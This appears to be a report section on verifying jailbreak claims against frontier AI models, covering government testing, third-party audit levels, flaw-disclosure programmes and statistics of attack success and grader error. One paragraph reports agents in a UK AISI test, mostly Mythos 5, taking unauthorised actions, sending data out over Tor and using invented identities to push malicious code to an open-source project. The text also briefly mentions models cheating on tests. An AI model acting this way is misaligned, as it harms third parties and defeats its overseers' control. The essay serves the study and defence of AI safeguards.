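President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities so that participants don't duplicate work, validates the flaws they find, and helps distribute patches in order of priority. It handles flaws in ordinary software, including those that AI tools find, and the order does not mention jailbreaks.

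A separate part of the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not name CAISI, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the process may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

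The order rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to impose a licence requirement on Fable 5. Developers who cooperate with the voluntary framework therefore cannot be sure that the government will not restrict their models by other means.

Anthropic made a broader offer after the controls ended. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the safeguards as well as the model, and have technical staff work with the evaluators. It will also take part in the clearinghouse and send officials its threat intelligence reports before publication. But the clearinghouse has no mandate for jailbreaks, and Anthropic says only that it will notify "appropriate government counterparts" of them. It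 is still unclear which office would receive a report like Amazon's and be responsible for testing it.

The CNAS proposal would settle that question. It came out on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and has four parts.

1. *Monthly meetings.* CAISI and the NSA would meet model providers every month to follow whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage.
2. *Central intake.* The two bodies would receive and test new jailbreak reports, share the results within the government and decide what the public could safely learn.
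3. *Severity assessment.* Officials would judge how many kinds of request the jailbreak unblocks, and whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent. They would also consider how dangerous the resulting content is, given what is already available, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.
4. *Calibrated response.* The government's action would depend on the assessment. Officials could seek a patch for one jailbreak, a broader correction of the safeguards, access only for users with verified identities, or the withdrawal of the model. They could also help likely targets to strengthen their own systems.

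CNAS says this process would inform the government's decisions without making them. In June, the process would at least have produced a test result before the government chose its response. The proposal does not settle some practical matters, such as how soon officials would have to answer and whether a developer could contest the answer. Since the same officials would also control disclosure, outsiders might learn no more about a future case than they did about Fable 5.

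### How long UK AISI needs to find a jailbreak

UK AISI's published record is the best available evidence of what a government team can do. The most recent figures for how quickly it finds jailbreaks are for Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal.

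In April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked because the deployed system had a configuration problem.

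Earlier models were easier to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to break for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours, and adds that testers found some way past the safeguards of every system. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that in May 2024, basic attacks on four models drew harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when testers tried each attack five times.

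Safeguards have clearly improved since 2024, but these results are hard to read as a steady trend. The tests covered different kinds of harm, and developers defend against some much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that a jailbreak takes about ten minutes for requests outside the areas where companies have invested most. The attackers' tools have also changed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems, so the six-hour result in April may reflect both stronger defences and a stronger attack.

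UK AISI has not updated these timings since. The red-team posts it listed between July and late November 2026 cover models that cheat in tests, agents that exceed their instructions, and the monitors meant to catch them. The existing timings still make a new jailbreak claim plausible from the start. A verifier will usually find it harder to assess the jailbreak's severity and the fix.

### Political pressure, small staff and voluntary access

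A government institute has no product of its own, but the officials above it have political interests. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off an earlier signing of the June order after prominent technology executives reportedly objected, and that the final text was narrower than the draft. A few weeks later, CAISI was assessing Fable 5 for the department that had restricted it. The NSA, the other body in the CNAS plan, had reportedly pressed for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

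Supporters of government testing can reply that a regular procedure makes pressure easier to resist, because officials would have to explain why they departed from it. This is a good argument for the CNAS process over the improvised one in June. The argument would be stronger if the institute had to publish its verdict, or at least a summary, before ministers or department heads chose a response.

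Staffing is also a problem. UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. That figure is old, but the institute's work has since become very broad. In 2026 it published on biological design tools, fraud, flattery by chatbots and the security of its own computers, as well as on jailbreaks. If several developers sent it a steady flow of reports, the same experts would be needed for both the reports and this other work. The June order calls for the government to hire more cybersecurity specialists, and Anthropic has offered staff and computing power to help government evaluators. Anthropic's help would ease the shortage, but the institute would then depend on a company whose safeguards it was supposed to check.

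The most serious weakness is that both CAISI and UK AISI need developers' voluntary agreement to test models. Neither has powers like those that EU law gives the European Commission over general-purpose models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Only selected US organisations had access to the model. The same had been true of Mythos 5, but UK AISI had been able to test it. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and neither side said whether it would receive the new model later.

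The refusal came a few weeks after a serious accident in UK AISI's own testing. AISI had given agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. Ticong reports that the institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some external cyber evaluations. No one has publicly given the accident as the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. The accident supports the developers' argument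 that wider access brings new risks, although Anthropic's own tests of Claude have also affected real systems.

UK AISI described new security measures on 1 October, and on 23 October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It has also continued to work with CAISI, and the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities in July. UK AISI missed the test of Mythos 5.1 and so lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch. Most outside reports of jailbreaks arrive after launch, when a verifier needs access to the live classifiers and the relevant logs. The framework in the June order would not provide this, because it covers access only before release.

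## The case for independent auditors and for open research

Government institutes can test only what developers let them test, and a developer that checks its own model has a financial reason to find little wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose that professional auditors with access to a developer's confidential records check its models. Longpre and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, want developers to protect anyone who tests a model in good faith and to make it easy to report problems. The proposals are compatible, and several people co-wrote both, but open researchers don't need a contract with the developer as auditors do, only an account and some assurance that they won't be sued.

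### Why published information is not enough

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Few outside testers have anything like this, and at the end of 2025 most had the same access as ordinary users.

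Brundage and colleagues would welcome more publication by developers, but they don't think it can settle whether a safeguard works. A company that described its classifiers in full would help the people trying to defeat them, and companies already withhold details of chemical and biological threats for similar reasons. Published test results are also hard to interpret without knowing the exact conditions of the test, or whether the company softened or left out bad results. And some of the riskiest systems are not sold to the public. One example is Mythos 5, which came out after the paper. Someone testing Fable 5 would learn little about how a Glasswing partner might misuse Mythos 5, which is less restricted.

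Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, and they don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. Financial auditing divides the work similarly, though its record is mixed. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about companies that certify themselves. It therefore proposes rules on how auditors are paid and on staff who move between a developer and its auditor. Some co-authors work for organisations such as METR, which already assesses frontier models and would gain business if developers had to hire auditors.

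The audits would cover the whole company as well as its best-known model. Alongside its public model, a developer may run preview versions for partners, customised versions for large clients and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor who tested only the public model could correctly find that it resists a jailbreak but miss a partner version that does not.

### Four levels of assurance

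Audits differ in how much the auditor checks directly and how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear to readers. Their cost estimates are very rough.

An AAL-1 audit, which provides limited assurance, covers one system and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an API, can switch the safety classifiers on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. This is enough to find basic safeguard failures and dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out. The audit won't reveal deliberate concealment, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. It costs about $300,000 to $600,000. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

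An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months at least and extends to the company's practices. The auditor can remove and examine every safeguard, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read records of release decisions and past incidents, and interview staff. The auditor also compares statistical signatures to confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. The audit can expose careless work and selective reporting of good results, but its findings still depend on the samples being representative and the company not actively lying. It might cost $1 million or more.

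At AAL-3, the high-assurance level, the lead auditor stays for several years, brings in specialists, and can examine any model, process or decision. Automated systems monitor the company's deployments and use of computing power. The auditor would detect most concealment, but might still miss a sophisticated deception that corrupted the monitoring itself.

At *AAL-4* (very high assurance), verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company is trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control and suggest that it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still defeat it. Audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a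 year.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A company might count as one of these if, within the past year, it had a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

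Suppose a researcher claims that a jailbreak makes a hosted model write working exploits, and the developer replies that its new classifier blocks the technique 99% of the time. The table applies the four levels to this case.

| Level | What the auditor could report | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The technique worked on the version supplied with the old classifier, and almost never worked with the new one | Whether customers get the same model and classifier |
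| AAL-2 | The tested model matches the public one, a sample of the developer's own trials gives similar results, and its records show how it handled the claim | Whether versions or records outside the sample would change the picture |
| AAL-3 | The new classifier has run on every relevant deployment since the fix, and no later change has let the technique through again | Whether someone has tampered with the monitoring |
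| AAL-4 | All of this holds even if the developer tried to show auditors a safer system than customers receive | Whether the developer used a method of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

An AAL-1 audit of the Fable 5 fix could have supplied much of the missing evidence, including how often Amazon's technique worked before and after the new classifier. It would have come too late to inform the decision to impose the controls, which officials made about a day after Jassy's call. No level of audit would have settled the policy dispute over test scripts for defenders.

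A full audit is also an expensive way to check one jailbreak. Auditors would probably do more good by examining how a developer handles all the reports it receives. With AAL-2 access, for instance, they could retest a random sample of the reports that a bounty programme rejected and publish the share that were valid.

### When the model changes after the audit

A developer may change a system the week after an audit. Relaxing a filter, adding a tool or sending some requests to a different model could reopen a jailbreak that the auditor had confirmed as fixed. Brundage and colleagues admit that conclusions at AAL-1 soon go out of date.

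One proposal is to check the parts of a company that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as safety culture and incident handling, once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated tools would monitor the model's behaviour and settings continuously and raise an alert when they changed. Each finding would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version and the safety configuration. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone reviewed it. Aviation authorities already require a company to have its certificate amended when its activities change in ways that no longer meet the requirements.

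This answer works well for a known jailbreak, since a program could run the old technique against the live model every day at little expense. It works less well for broader claims about safety. Nobody has agreed how much a model must change before a finding lapses, and under a strict rule, findings on a frequently updated model would rarely be valid. The paper's recommended minimum does not include continuous monitoring. AAL-2 includes some, but extensive monitoring begins at AAL-3, which the paper calls very difficult at present.

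An audit can also go out of date when someone invents a new attack, even if the system hasn't changed. Software that checks the model for changes would not detect this. A credible report of a new jailbreak could trigger a review, as a serious incident would, but only if the auditor received the report.

### Opening the work to any competent tester

In a 2025 paper, Longpre and Appel estimate that thousands of independent researchers could help find and fix flaws in AI systems. Many now do not report the flaws they find, because they lack legal protection or do not know where to send a report. Others tell only one developer. The paper's 34 authors include people from Google and Microsoft, and from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell the kind of reporting service the paper recommends. It builds on *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, in which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed adapting the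 software disclosure process to AI flaws that are not security problems.

The standard flaw report is meant to save work for both researchers and the companies that receive their reports. It describes the flaw, lists the steps to reproduce it, and includes tags that help the recipient decide what to deal with first. The form fills in some fields automatically and leaves others optional. A researcher could send the same report to several companies.

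Rules of engagement would define what researchers may do while testing. Many terms of service prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and these clauses, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety research. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules.

They also ask each developer to run a disclosure programme that accepts reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws. The programme should let researchers report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the problem, which a plain email address does not allow. Developers could add bounties to encourage more reports.

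Existing channels fall well short of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name, or left further details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the product used to access the model, and the location.

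Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs people to buttons inside its products that let them flag a bad answer but not explain the technique behind it.

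Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes closest to the open model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the government's action over Fable 5 explains why the cyber programme is much more open than the biological one, which handles risks at least as grave. They have an interest in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

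### What protection researchers have

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action and, in its stronger forms, from account bans. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies discourage research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose safety flaws. A researcher who studies a hosted model can't continue without an account, so a ban may stop the work even if nobody sues.

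Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith, and the promise does not mention account bans. The policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and systems but excludes adversarial testing of the models, although Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate address. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude therefore can't safely assume the legal promise applies.

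A 2024 version of OpenAI's bug bounty rules went further, extending safe harbour to research on "model issues" that followed the policy, though it offered no reward for ordinary reports on these issues. OpenAI has since changed its bounties considerably, so researchers should check whether the current rules for each one still promise this safe harbour.

HackerOne (2026) has the broadest wording. Its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January, covers attempts to bypass safety measures and to draw unintended outputs from a model. HackerOne argues that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. This is much better for researchers than Anthropic's "sole determination". However, the safe harbour protects researchers only if the developer has adopted it. Any developer with a HackerOne programme can do so, but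 HackerOne turns on only its older safe harbour, for conventional systems, by default. When Anthropic closed its former disclosure programme on HackerOne, the page listed the older protection but not the newer one. Anthropic's current programmes may have different terms.

US law adds limited protection. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It may also not cover research on harmful content, which is not usually considered security research. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, say their company has urged the department to extend the policy to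 AI research and has supported an exemption from copyright restrictions.

Developers can't waive every law. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing the evidence or sending it to the developer may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool described in their 2026 paper, starts with a question about such material. If the user says yes, it directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report.

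### A centre for flaws that affect several developers

Longpre and Appel propose a central body, an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, that would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long everyone should keep the flaw secret and would consider requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that recipients could subscribe to tags, so that Meta would receive every report about one of its Llama models and an agency would receive those about cybersecurity.

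FLARE-AI is the most direct attempt to build a system for reporting flaws in AI. The user answers three yes-or-no questions, which determine the rest of the form, and then fills in at least six required fields. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests where to send it. At its public release in July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept them.

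One of its connections is to CERT/CC, whose specialists will review the reports and, if they see reason to, coordinate disclosure among the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI team, said CERT/CC could check across platforms and issue CVE numbers. That should work well for a flaw in a tool that many AI products share. It is less clear what CERT/CC would do with a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the CVE system suits such flaws poorly.

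Companies have also made their own arrangements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has an agreement for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but the public doesn't know how much they use it. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a separate alliance, launched on 27 July, that plans to collect and analyse reports of AI incidents and notify affected parties. It had more than 120 member organisations in early August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them.

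Parts of a coordination centre existed by late 2026, but apparently no single body was receiving jailbreak reports and passing them to all the leading developers. A centre that only passed reports on would not verify them. FLARE-AI checks that the user has completed the form, but somebody else has to test the claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak against a common standard with help from outside specialists, notify affected companies and governments at the same time, and publish how long each developer took to fix its models. They also want developers that still grade reports themselves to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Developers would lose some control over what counts as serious, which may make them reluctant to join.

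### Too many weak reports

If anyone can report a flaw, many reports will be wrong, trivial or already known. AI tools have already increased the number of reports of software flaws, and they also make it easier to write a convincing report about a model. Anonymous reports are harder to screen because the recipient can't consider the sender's record. A tool that sends one report to many organisations could make each of them waste time on the same mistake.

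Supporters of open reporting hope that better report forms will reduce the work of triage. A report that gives the exact model version and the success rate is quicker to check than a screenshot on social media, and a triage team can set aside reports that lack these details. OpenAI's rule that an agent attack must succeed at least half the time filters reports in a similar way, but it would also exclude a dangerous technique that works one time in five. A central body could save more effort by testing each claim once for all the companies concerned.

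There is little evidence yet on whether this would be enough. The FLARE-AI paper draws on consultations with 49 experts and observations of security researchers using early versions to report real flaws, but it leaves the effects on reporting and triage to future work. Available figures on existing programmes don't help much either. Particle News, an aggregator, says OpenAI's security bounty has rewarded 409 issues since April 2023, but the number of worthless reports that staff had to read to find them would be more useful here.

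Developers could also limit the number of reports by accepting them only from vetted researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have their clearinghouse check the identity of everyone who submits a report. This gives up some of the openness that Longpre and Appel want, and might deter researchers who need to stay anonymous. The loss seems easier to justify for reports about biological weapons than for reports about a flaw in a shopping agent.

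### The spread of dangerous methods

Open research also produces working jailbreaks, which criminals can use until somebody fixes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and they agree that researchers should not publish a powerful jailbreak while it still works.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that current secrecy rules make this more likely. A researcher who refuses to sign a permanent non-disclosure agreement often has no other safe way to report a biological jailbreak, and many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Under their proposal, full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers immediately. Anthropic already lets people report similar flaws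 in conventional systems to other companies, but its biological bounty leaves unclear whether they can do the same.

The value of keeping a technique secret depends on how easily others could find it. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, already public methods. Suppressing a single report does little to stop attackers when weaknesses are this common. Secrecy matters more when a skilled team needs many hours to find a weakness, because few attackers could repeat the work.

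A coordination centre would bring its own risks. Longpre and colleagues warn that a store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore lets users create a report without its server keeping a copy, although every organisation that receives the report still has one.

The software model also depends on developers being able to fix a flaw before the period of secrecy ends. Google says problems of this kind need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 gives them some support. Anthropic had a new classifier within about three weeks, though it also blocked more harmless requests. If a fix takes much longer, the centre will have to choose between extending the secrecy and letting people describe a weakness that still exists. Withholding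 the full prompt makes publication safer, but other researchers then can't test the claim.

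## Can a reported vulnerability be confirmed reliably?

A verifier with the full prompt and the right version of the system can usually tell quickly whether a jailbreak works at all. Determining how often it works, or whether a fix has removed it, is harder. The results depend on the number of attempts and on the grader, the person or program that decides whether each response counts as a success. Programs do most of the grading, and several recent studies have found them unreliable on jailbreaks.

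Suppose a researcher says, as in the discussion of audits, that a jailbreak makes a hosted model write working exploits. A verifier tries it 50 times and succeeds 7 times, an attack success rate of 14%.

### Before the first attempt

The verifier starts by writing down the claim and the system it concerns. A testable claim would be that the technique makes a named version of the model write code that triggers a certain kind of flaw within a single exchange. "The model writes exploits" is too vague. The record of the system should include the model version, its standing instructions, the settings that control how much its answers vary, the classifiers around it and the tools it can use. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) lists the records that auditors would need from a jailbreak test, including every prompt and answer with its time, the attack settings, the version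 of the grader, and digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. For a system like Fable 5, the log must also show which model wrote each answer.

The verifier should next set the criterion for success, before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to score borderline answers according to whether the claim already looks true. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing a model by attacking it). Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

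Wan and her co-authors distinguish between criteria that test whether the model did what was requested and criteria that test whether the result could cause harm. They counted an answer to a request about weapons or hacking if it supplied the steps, even if the steps would not work, but they counted a fake news story only if it was plausible enough to do damage. A verifier checking exploit code written by a model could be stricter and run it on an isolated machine, counting a success only if the code triggers the flaw, which leaves little room for the grader's opinion. Nobody can safely test instructions for growing a pathogen this way, so the verifier has to rely on expert readers.

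A criterion that suits one claim may be wrong for another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. This rule correctly flags an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it. It also flags an answer that approves of the crime without giving any help, and such an answer would be irrelevant to a claim about working exploits.

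The test requests also have to be ones the model should refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-read 160 requests that an earlier study had treated as harmful. Ten of them concerned politics, a category in which the earlier study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. They judged that one of the ten asked for something that would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

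### Running the test and counting the successes

The verifier repeats the reported requests, then tries new ones of the same kind. The reporter may have kept only the examples that worked, perhaps without meaning to, in which case testing those alone would exaggerate the success rate. Benchmark designers have a similar problem. Maple and colleagues used one set of prompts to choose each attack's settings and another to measure the results. But they discovered after the test that one of the tested models had also helped generate and tune the attacks, which may have made it look more vulnerable than it was.

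The verifier also needs control attempts, in which the model receives the same requests without the jailbreak. Someone then removes the labels and shuffles the answers so that the grader can't tell which came from the jailbreak attempts. This blind grading takes little effort, and it matters most when the grader works for the developer or the reporter.

Fifty attempts give only a rough idea of the true rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *r* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

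[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 7 successes in 50 attempts, the confidence interval for the jailbreak's success rate runs from about 7% to 26%. With 70 successes in 500 attempts, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 11% and 17%. This uncertainty hardly affects whether the jailbreak can be shown to exist, since a single genuine success would establish that, but it matters a great deal when someone compares the rate with another model's or with the rate after a fix.

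### When the grader is wrong

The verifier's 14% is the rate that the grader reported, which may differ from the true one. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader counts as successes, and specificity is the share of failures that it counts as failures. If the true rate is *p*, then on average the grader reports a rate *q*:

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

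The first part is the real successes that the grader catches, and the second is the failures that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how grading errors distort comparisons. Solving it for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.09 / 0.85, or about 11%. On average, about two of the seven reported successes would be false.

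The result depends heavily on specificity because most attempts fail, and the grader could wrongly mark any of those failures as a success. If specificity were 86%, the corrected success rate would be zero, and all seven successes could be the grader's mistakes. A verifier normally estimates specificity by having people label a sample of answers. If they label 100 failures and find that the grader got 5 wrong, the true specificity could be between about 89% and 98%. The corrected success rate would then be between 4% and 13%, and the small number of attempts adds further uncertainty. With only seven successes, it is better for an expert to read all of them and a sample of the failures. The formula is more useful in tests with thousands of answers.

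Real graders are often worse than the one in this example. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 answers from two older open-weight models (which anyone can download) to eight automated graders. One of the researchers labelled the answers by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The automated graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the graders disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

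A verifier who checks only a grader's overall success rate can miss many errors. In the same experiment, OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 successes and the human labeller counted 48, but they agreed on only 13. The tool missed 35 successes and wrongly counted 45 other answers, many of which were refusals of requests about bombs or weapons.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between graders. The researchers ran eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. One type of jailbreak scored 96.0% with a grader that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request. The 96.0% figure was therefore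 far too high, but nobody can confirm the 2.7% figure without human labels for all the answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most pessimistic study, compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did little better than chance. Its sample was unusually difficult, however, because people labelled only answers that another program had already flagged as harmful. They judged about 22% of these to be harmful, and the study measured accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. A grader that does badly on this sample may still handle plain refusals well. The eight graders that Wan and colleagues tested all agreed on 928 of 1,040 answers, nearly all of them failures, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 real successes. Automated graders can therefore save a verifier a lot of reading, but people still have to judge the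 doubtful answers, which largely determine the success rate.

Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that graders were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, probably because they share weaknesses. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because a grader may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rate is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because most of the grader's errors on the first are missed successes and most on the second are failures counted as successes. A verifier who compares two models, or the same model before and after a fix, should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each.

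### Many tries and few requests

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A classifier that blocks a technique 99% of the time may therefore do little to stop someone who can try it a hundred times without losing their account. At the running example's rate of 14%, at least one of ten tries would succeed 78% of the time.

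Repeated tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses every time, but the grader wrongly counts 5% of its refusals as successes. After 100 tries, there is a 99% chance that the grader has reported at least one success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in practice. In one comparison, a technique that generates many answers and keeps the most promising one had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false successes. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first.

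Success rates based on different numbers of tries are not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The study tried the new one 392 times on each request and the established one only once. A technique that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which jailbreak is better. Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the number and arrangement of tries can reverse a ranking. In their test, one jailbreak went from 32 percentage points ahead of another to 50 points behind it.

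A verifier also learns little about other requests by trying one request many times. Suppose the verifier in the example used ten requests, tried each five times, and got all seven successes from two of them. The jailbreak apparently works on those two and may not work on the other eight. The Wilson interval above would then be too narrow, because it was calculated as if all 50 attempts were independent. A standard adjustment divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tries per request and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one request are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 50 attempts count as about 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 4% and 37%.

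The formula for repeated tries can go wrong for the same reason. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, the average success rate is 1%. Trying every request a hundred times would still succeed on only 1% of them, not the 63% the formula gives. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this on two Llama 2 models. Under most sampling settings, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time on average, but the settings changed how the successes were spread over the requests, so the success rate over 49 tries varied considerably.

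A useful report gives the number of different requests tested, along with the number of attempts and the results for each. A verifier with 50 attempts should try 50 different requests once each to learn how widely a jailbreak works, or repeat one dangerous request 50 times to learn how reliably it works for that request.

### What the jailbreak adds

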